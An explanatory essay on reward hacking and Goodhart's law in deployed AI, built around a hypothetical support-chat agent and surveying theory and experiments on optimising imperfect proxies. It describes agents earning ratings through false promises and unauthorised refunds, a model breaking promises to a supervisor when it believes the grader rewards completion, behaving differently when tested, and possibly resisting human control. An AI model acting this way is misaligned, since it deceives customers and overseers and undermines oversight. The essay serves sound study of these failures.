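# Optimisation pressure in deployed AI systems and ways to limit it

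## What optimisation pressure is and where it enters a system in use

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours behaviour that scores higher on some measure. The process can be training, where an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better, or selection, where people or software try several versions or answers and keep the top scorer. Developers cannot compute whether an answer is good or a customer well served, so the pressure nearly always acts on something they can count that usually goes along with good results, such as clicks, star ratings or passed tests.

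Suppose a broadband company puts an AI agent on its support chat. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools to complete a task. This one reads the customer's account, looks up company policy, issues refunds and closes tickets. After each chat, the customer can leave one to five stars. The company's true objective is to solve customers' problems honestly and at a bearable cost, but nobody measures that directly. The average star rating is the proxy. The two mostly move together, because people whose connection works again tend to leave five stars. But people also leave five stars for a refund that company policy forbids, or for a warm assurance that an engineer will come tomorrow when nobody has booked one. An agent that earns its stars this way is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails or harms the true objective.

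In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective for a request x and a response y as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), and they call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. They call a proxy misspecified when it ranks responses in a different order from the true objective. The ranking matters more than the size of the gap, because an error does harm only if it favours some answers over others. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer that is too generous by the same amount for every answer is harmless, since the same answers still come out on top.

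Definitions of reward hacking differ slightly. Wang and colleagues use the term when the true objective gets worse as the proxy rises, while Wahi also includes cases where the score rises but quality doesn't change. The broader definition is more practical for the broadband company because it sees its star ratings rise in either case.

### Goodhart's law

The general observation is much older than language models. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called this observation, now known as Goodhart's law, "a throwaway line in a speech". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the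 data were collected, and that steering by it changes those conditions. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*, which drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart wrote about statistical relationships that a government tries to exploit, but the popular version of his law covers exam results, hospital targets and any other numerical measure. Neither version specifies how quickly or how completely a measure fails, and a measure can stay useful under considerable pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the failure can happen.

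In Goodhart's setting, people knowingly respond to the target, but a machine can produce the same result without anyone gaming it. The standard early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It averaged 20 per cent more points than human players despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way.

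The training had worked as designed, raising the number it was meant to raise. OpenAI drew the general lesson that developers often fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". The boat's failure is easy to spot, because anyone who watches a minute of play can see it burning and going in circles. A support agent that earns high star ratings by falsely reassuring customers is harder to catch, because it looks like a good one in both the chat log and the dashboard.

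### How the pressure reaches a deployed system

Optimisation pressure can enter a system through reinforcement learning (RL) before release. RL makes behaviour more likely when a higher score follows it, and the score can come from several sources. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then trains against that prediction. The broadband company could build such a reward model from old chats and their star ratings. According to Wang and colleagues, the weakness is that the reward model combines many considerations into a single number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting that regularly pleased raters raises the score by itself. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge, and the trained model then learns faults that the judge fails to detect. Others use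 automatic checks, such as unit tests for code. The broadband company could similarly check that the ticket is marked "resolved" when the chat ends. This check is objective, but an agent can pass it by closing the ticket without fixing the router.

Optimisation pressure can continue after release. Suppose the company retrains the agent every month on the latest ratings. Each round starts from the behaviour that the previous round favoured, so a small habit can grow. The data also shift. If annoyed customers leave before the survey appears, an agent that drives them away early will have a better average rating than one that keeps them talking. The company may notice and change the scoring, perhaps by discounting chats with unauthorised refunds, but the next round of training will then push the agent towards any loopholes in the new rule. Wahi distinguishes this alternation between training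 and scoring changes from repeated training against a fixed scorer, because a defence that works for one may do nothing for the other.

A more cautious company might keep customer ratings out of its training data but still use them to choose which version of the agent to release. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns half of the chats to each of two versions and releases the one with the higher ratings. If one version happens to promise more than the company can deliver, and customers like that, that version wins, and the engineers may never read the replies that made the difference. A single test is weak selection, but the effect accumulates when the company runs a test every week, each starting from the last winner.

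Pressure can also act within a single conversation. In best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the agent drafts 16 replies, a program predicts the star rating each would get, and the customer sees the one with the highest prediction. The model does not change, and it might have given any of these replies anyway, but the selection changes how often rare replies reach customers. If one draft in a hundred contains an unauthorised refund and the program always ranks such drafts first, 1 per cent of customers get the refund with a single draft, about 15 per cent with 16 drafts, and about 63 per cent with 100. An agent that retries a task until an automatic check accepts the result runs a similar search, one attempt at a time.

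Optimisation pressure can also enter through the instructions. Developers usually place a standing text, the system prompt, before every conversation, and the company might write into it "keep your average rating above 4.8". This tells the agent explicitly to pursue the proxy, without ruling out bad ways of doing so. Companies also let software revise the prompt and keep whichever wording scores best. Wahi reports that one such revision in a production system raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision at its actual job, identifying defects, had not changed. People can read a prompt, compare versions and roll it back, though a one-line change can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee from the text.

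The last channel is the market outside the company. If several vendors sell support agents and buyers compare them by average rating, the vendor whose agent gives refunds most freely wins contracts, and stricter vendors lose business or make their own agents more lenient. This can happen without any engineer intending it. Market pressure is slower and cruder than training, and it is the one channel that a single company cannot switch off. It is probably also the hardest to study, since nobody can run the same market twice.

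### KL divergence, a gauge of the push

To compare weak pressure with strong, researchers need a number for how far a system has moved from where it started. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p(y) for the probability that the original system gives response y, and q(y) for the probability under the new one. Then

KL = the average of ln( q(y) / p(y) ), over responses y that the new system gives.

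The divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, taken over the responses the new system produces. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. If the support agent used to offer a voucher in 10 per cent of chats and now does so in 50 per cent, and is otherwise the same, the divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

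For best-of-n there is a shortcut that needs only n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from giving every possible reply a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score, so that a random draft is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n drafts then has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times more likely selection makes that rank. The average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning drafts is ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n). For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The number grows slowly with n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to about 6 nats with n = 1,000, and needed n = 60,000 to reach 10.

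Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n drafts, as one would expect of replies several sentences long. It can be far off when there are few possible answers. If the agent only chooses between "refund" and "no refund", and starts at even odds, sampling can move it by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps rising as n grows.

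A worse limitation of KL is that it measures any change in behaviour, harmful or not. Suppose the support agent used to end 99 replies in 100 with the company's slogan and now does so in 1 of 100. That shift is about 4.5 nats and harms nobody. If the agent used to invent an engineer's visit in one chat in 10,000 and now does so in one in 1,000, the shift is more harmful but only about 0.0014 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same general point, and also found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n to get a comparable effect. They conclude that KL works for tracking one method as optimisation increases, but that researchers should not use it to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

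### Shaped by a score, or pursuing it

Everything described so far applies even to a system that has no concept of a rating. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle well because a human designer searched through possible shapes for one that would. The cap is not trying to do anything. Similarly, a support agent can apologise at length and offer vouchers because such replies scored well in training, and it would keep doing so even if nobody surveyed the customers.

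A different agent might have learned that there is a survey and let its beliefs about the survey guide its behaviour. The two agents could be indistinguishable while the survey is running. But if the survey is removed, or the agent comes to believe that the rater now likes something else, only the second agent's behaviour changes.

Whether training tends to produce the second kind is disputed. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people had too readily assumed it does. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations for recognising and picking up rubbish, but does not by itself create a desire for reward. Selecting for something does not in general produce a system that aims at it. The essay gives the example of evolution, which selected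 for genetic fitness and produced animals that want other things. Turner acknowledges not having worked out what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders, so it may already have thoughts about them that RL could strengthen.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's implied that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots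 from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model's behaviour had come to depend more on its beliefs about the grader during the run.

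That is strong evidence for one model family, but it may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* suggests one possible reason for such differences. In its toy mathematical model, reasoning about reward becomes dominant when the training tasks are diverse enough, because working out what the grader rewards carries over to new tasks better than habits suited to a single task. This explanation is still a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which is roughly what is needed to settle the question.

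### Tests and use as evidence

This distinction affects how far a good test result can be trusted. Højmark and colleagues point out that if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' intentions and one that follows the grader give the same answers. Running more of these tests will not distinguish the two. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI researchers report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on observing behaviour. On the support desk, that would mean an agent that refuses improper refunds to the company's test customers but grants them to real ones.

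Other differences do not depend on such awareness. A test suite is small, so it can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs in one chat in 100,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 chats, but it will occur about ten times a year at a desk that handles a million chats a year. The pressure also differs if the company tested single replies and then switched on best-of-16, or has retrained the agent twice since the test. A test environment may also leave out things that the agent should weigh against its task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this last point. In a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, selection favours an agent that always takes the action that completes the task over every policy that sometimes gives way to another aim. In the paper's model of an environment with people, that agent's losses compared with the best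 policy have no upper limit.

Evidence from deployment has the opposite weakness. It involves real customers and refunds, but several channels exert optimisation pressure at once, there is seldom an untouched copy of the agent to compare with, and the star rating itself is often the only record of how things went.

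## What the mathematics says about optimising an imperfect measure

A mathematical model defines the true objective, how the proxy differs from it and how strongly the proxy is optimised, which avoids the difficulties of interpreting results from tests and deployments. The conclusions follow with certainty, but only for systems that meet the model's assumptions. Most theoretical disagreement about reward hacking is over which assumptions fit real systems.

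### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, because choosing the option with the highest score means selecting partly for noise. If the broadband company releases whichever version of its agent had the best ratings last week, it selects partly for quality and partly for luck, so that version will usually get lower ratings next week.

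Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range anyone has observed. For example, longer replies may have earned better ratings in past chats where no reply exceeded 200 words. An agent selected for length on that evidence may write replies of 2,000 words.

In causal failure, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Short chats correlate with happy customers because simple problems are quick to fix. If the agent starts cutting chats short, the average length falls but customers' routers stay broken.

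Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. For example, customers who discover that threatening a one-star rating gets them a refund will make the threat more often. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the bounty that the British supposedly paid for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

### The best of a thousand

Regressional failure is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose each draft reply has a true value V, and a program that predicts ratings gives it the score U = V + X, where X is the program's error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The support agent drafts 1,000 replies and sends the one with the highest U.

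The variances add, so U has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of any given score:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The winning reply therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, compared with 3.24 if the predictor had no error. The company's dashboard shows twice the improvement that customers got, but their improvement is real, and drafting more replies would increase it.

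That last conclusion depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Its variance is 0.75, so judged by variance, this predictor is more accurate than the last one. The table shows the average true value of the replies selected on U.

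| Share of replies kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 27,000 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The two predictors do equally well under mild selection, but the second, with its heavy-tailed error, becomes useless under strong selection. Its top millionth of replies have scores above about 100. A true value of even 6 occurs only about once in a billion drafts, while an error of 100 occurs once in a million. Nearly all of these replies therefore scored so high through error alone, and since the error is unrelated to quality, they are about as good as a random draft.

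Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. As the threshold on U rises, the expected true value returns to its unselected average if V has a finite mean, the error is independent of V and subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. They also prove that a heavy-tailed score can rise without limit while KL divergence stays close to zero. The outcome for the case in the table is milder than the paper's title suggests, since the customer gets an average reply and the company has wasted its computing.

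El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponentially distributed error, the expected goal climbs to a plateau as the proxy score rises, which they call weak Goodhart. With a power-law error (like the 1/x³ above), the expected goal climbs and then falls back to its unselected average. They call this strong Goodhart, because past the peak, higher scores go with worse results.

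They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is not general, though. When the goal also follows a power law, selection in their computed example becomes counterproductive only at about one in four million, whereas the rule would put the limit at one in 256.

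### Errors that depend on the true value

Assuming that a measure's error is independent of true value simplifies the proofs, but the assumption is implausible for a support desk. A rating predictor that overrates a confident tone will make its largest errors on replies that sound confident without good grounds. When error and value are linked, the thickness of the error distribution's tail no longer determines the outcome by itself.

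Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails. True quality, V, is standard normal, and the error in the score has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but almost all very high scores go to middling replies. Kwa and colleagues say that expected true quality tends to 0 as selection becomes more extreme. It should tend to 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling replies, but they are right that quality stops improving while scores rise without limit.

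El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal among the top scorers falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where outcomes are worse. A rating predictor would behave like this if its largest overestimates were for the most harmful replies.

Dependence can also be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let goal and error be jointly normal with any correlation between them. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

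(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

The numerator is the covariance between goal and proxy. In this setting, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal therefore stays useful at any pressure, even though the correlation among the top scorers fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. They also construct a case in which the goal is exponentially distributed and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, whereas the results for independent errors would suggest the reverse.

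### Proxies that cannot be hacked

One might hope to design a proxy that is safe however hard anyone pushes on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what that would take. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ with

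J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

An unhackable proxy may treat unequal policies as equal, but never reverses a strict preference.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours a clean attic over a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can instead choose at random whether to clean, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, then scores 0.1 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

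This is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that some policy can be adjusted slightly in every direction. Then, if a proxy is unhackable, either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each non-constant reward increases fastest in one fixed direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the proxy and the true reward share that direction, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

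The result is more favourable when there are finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem: if the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line, every reward function has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. This applies to a company choosing among five finished versions of its agent, while RL, which adjusts probabilities continuously, is closer to the impossible case. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the proxy may be useless for telling apart the versions that matter.

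The definition is very strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever reach either one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose an alternative in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this condition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is also closer to a company's practical question of whether optimising the rating will leave its customers worse off than before.

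### Omitted features, and why reward rises before it falls

A common way to get a proxy wrong is to leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this case. It describes the world by a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The true utility rises with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A constraint function, which also rises with every feature, cannot exceed a fixed limit. All three functions are continuous. If optimisation converges to a state that maximises the proxy, then every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would leave room under the limit to raise a measured feature, which would raise the proxy further.

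The theorem does not by itself imply that people end up worse off. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows this with an example that has two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, and a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x of about 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from (3, 3), the true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because y can fall by only 2 while x gains about 2.25.

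Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for harm. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set when the lower limits on features are ignored. This holds exactly when, for every proxy and every utility level, there is some omitted feature whose lower limit, if low enough, would let proxy optimisation reduce true utility to that level. Neth objects that the limits may not be that low, and that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. His simpler condition is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Proxy optimisation then ends below the starting point. This seems a fair description of a support desk whose rating ignores honesty, since few companies would accept wholly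 dishonest support in exchange for better ratings.

These results concern where optimisation ends, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains how training gets there, using the same geometry as Skalse and colleagues. The achievable frequencies of states and actions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training that follows the steepest route up the proxy moves in a straight line until it meets a face, then slides along it. If the directions of steepest increase for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward can rise along the straight line. At the face, the route bends, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

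A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Let x and y be at least 0, with x + y at most 4. The proxy is x and the true reward is x + 3y. Starting from (0, 2), training raises x until it reaches (2, 2), and the true reward rises from 6 to 8. To increase x further, training must follow the edge x + y = 4, losing one unit of y for each unit of x gained, until it reaches (4, 0), where the true reward is 4. The proxy rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the proxy alone. Such a decline is possible under this theory but not inevitable. If the true reward were 3x + y, it would rise along the whole route.

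### How much a designer would have to specify

If a proxy fails because it leaves things out, one answer is to add more to it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy would need before a highly capable agent could safely maximise it. Their proxies are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.

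The paper defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the expected reward from competently maximising a meaningless objective. The paper assumes that this is much worse, since a powerful agent rearranging the world for arbitrary reasons does more damage than an incompetent one.

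To stay above the threshold V†, the information that the proxy carries about the true reward must be at least

(1/p) × KL( V† ‖ b ).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could achieve any single outcome it aims for. The number b is the average reward from maximising a meaningless objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The KL term compares two coin flips with success probabilities V† and b, and it grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer cannot know which safe outcomes will be achievable and so has to describe many.

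With V† = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but feasible for a desk with a million chats a year. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because they assume that describing one outcome takes terabytes. But the bound measures the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

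It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem lets outcomes within a known group share a reward, but still allows no learning from one group to another. Reward models, by contrast, are useful because they generalise to new cases, though imperfectly.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They tie the agent to a harmless starting distribution of policies, and a parameter λ sets how strongly the agent may depart from that distribution to pursue the proxy. If some of the baseline policies are sometimes better than others, then for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget and some value of λ let the agent do better than the uninformed baseline. Limiting an agent's capability can therefore lead to good outcomes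 in cases where unlimited capability would lead to disaster. The proof does not give a way to find λ or show that the gain is large. They also leave open how far their results apply to models that developers train, freeze and then deploy, since such a model does not explicitly maximise anything while in use.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue more boldly that reward hacking is a structural feature of any optimised agent and cannot be fixed like a bug. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's (1991) economic model, in which employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

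In Wang and Huang's version, quality has N dimensions and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. It gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the true objective, where λ is between 0 and 1 (and unrelated to Marklund and colleagues' parameter). Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the uncovered dimensions than is ideal, that it typically puts in less, and that total quality falls short of the ideal. The "equilibrium" is the agent's best response to a fixed evaluation.

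Suppose the support agent divides its effort between being pleasant, which the rating covers, and being accurate, which it does not. The company values both equally, λ is 0.5, the rating gives pleasantness its true weight, and the return on effort is the square root of the effort. The agent then spends 80 per cent of its effort on pleasantness and 20 per cent on accuracy, whereas the ideal split is equal. Total quality is about 5 per cent below the ideal. The proposition guarantees some shortfall, but not necessarily a large one, and it doesn't establish whether the agent is better or worse than it was before optimisation. An agent can distort its effort in this way and still be much better than it was.

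Wang and Huang also claim that hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools. Tools interact in pairs, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. If every pair matters and the company can cover five dimensions per tool, it covers 50 of 55 dimensions with 10 tools but only 500 of 5,050 with 100. The warning about falling coverage is sensible, but growing harm does not follow from the model. With the other numbers from the support example unchanged, the loss is about 5 per cent when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 3.5 per cent when it covers a tenth and 0.5 per cent when it covers a hundredth. An evaluation that covers almost no dimensions barely distorts the agent's behaviour, so the agent falls back on the part of its behaviour that follows the true objective. The model would predict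 growing harm only with the added assumption that the agent cares more about the evaluation as coverage shrinks.

Distortion arises when a score gives some dimensions the wrong weight or none, which is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown. Wang and Huang are therefore also wrong to argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because it is only one number, since a single score equal to the true objective would cause no distortion. Their claim that patching one loophole leaves the others open is better supported. Whether the remaining loopholes are serious depends on the weights, which a developer can estimate.

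### When deployment changes the data

In all the models so far, the proxy and the goal stand still while the system moves. A deployed system also changes the people and records that later serve to judge it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this a formal treatment in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The quantity to minimise is then

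PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ).

The model's settings affect both its decisions and the data. Ordinary retraining finds the best model for the data that the current model produced, as if switching to the new model would not change the data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a stable point, a model that is optimal for the data it produces. This holds if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single bottom) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Suppose the support agent learns what voucher unhappy customers expect, and they expect £4 plus half of whatever the agent currently gives. If the agent starts by giving nothing, monthly retraining produces vouchers of £4, £6, £7, £7.50 and so on towards £8. If customers instead expected £1.20 more for every extra pound the agent gave, the vouchers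 would grow without limit.

At £8, the model predicts expectations perfectly, so monthly checks would find nothing wrong. Yet customers expected half as much before the agent arrived, and the loss never included the company's interest in keeping costs bearable. Stability means that the model and its data match, but it is no evidence that either matches the true objective.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that a test on historical data can mislead because it uses a fixed sample, while real performance depends on the data that result from deploying the system. They simulated a recommender whose users drift towards what they have already seen, with a test that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test score and true performance had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm had a true score of 56,539, while the one with the highest test score had a true score of only 986.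 They caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about practice. It does show that the algorithm with the highest test score can perform very badly even when test scores and true performance are fairly strongly correlated across all candidates. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, because deployment changes the relationship that the test relied on.

### The argument for a principled limit

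Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, combine several of these results to argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They start from the point that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective, contrary to a common assumption in machine learning. The model can represent only some functions, the data are a finite sample, and training stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer intended. For both reasons, the model's behaviour will always differ from that intention.

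They then conclude from results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi that the tail of the discrepancy largely determines whether further optimisation helps or harms. Nobody can compute that tail or locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal has no formal expression. In a complex system the discrepancy can grow in many directions, so they regard strong failure as "a plausible default". They expect such failure in increasingly autonomous systems to take the form of resistance to human control, which could be irreversible. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of models.

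The weakest step is the inference that strong failure is the default because the breaking point is unknown. The breaking point might be close, might lie far beyond any pressure that developers will apply, or might not exist. Not knowing where it is doesn't make the first possibility more likely. Maier and colleagues try to support the inference by stating that avoiding strong failure requires a discrepancy with a thinner tail than the goal. Their own sources contradict this. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model with a bounded goal and an exponential discrepancy, the discrepancy has the thicker tail, and the result is a harmless plateau. When the goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, a positively correlated proxy remains useful however strong the selection.

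Tails can also be studied empirically. The true goal may have no formula, but people can still judge samples of a system's output, and anyone can examine the distribution of a reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. They found that the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. They found no clear sign of heavy tails elsewhere, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A one-to-five-star rating cannot have a heavy tail because it is bounded, but optimising it can still fail in other ways. For example, a customer can give five stars for a false promise.

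The better defence of Maier and colleagues is that a measure's error may depend on the quality being measured. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed errors independent of quality should prevent over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in experiments with reward models. The explanation Kwa and colleagues prefer is that error and quality are linked. If such links are common, finding that errors are light-tailed gives little assurance against over-optimisation. Feedback after deployment adds to the risk, because it can create discrepancies that were absent from any sample taken beforehand. None of this makes strong failure the default, but developers cannot rule it out by inspecting their scores.

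The argument would then depend more on irreversibility than on the claim about defaults. If a mistake could never be undone, even a modest probability of strong failure might justify a limit. But the argument would also rely more on its last step, from misdirected optimisation to loss of control, which none of the theorems about tails addresses. Maier and colleagues derive that step from the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, and they acknowledge that some philosophers and researchers dispute this.

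A limit is also hard to set in practice, because nobody can tell whether it leaves a safety margin without knowing where the breaking point is. It may be so low that it gives up real benefits or so high that it protects nobody. The alternatives also need information, though less of it. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Neth suggests optimising until things start to get worse, then stopping and building a better proxy, but notes that this works only if someone can detect the decline and the system can still be switched off. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the designer watches the agent act. These approaches seem workable for a support desk, where the harms are refunds and broken promises. They are least convincing for the systems that most worry Maier and colleagues, where the first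 visible decline might come too late to reverse.

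## Training experiments in which the score and the aim came apart

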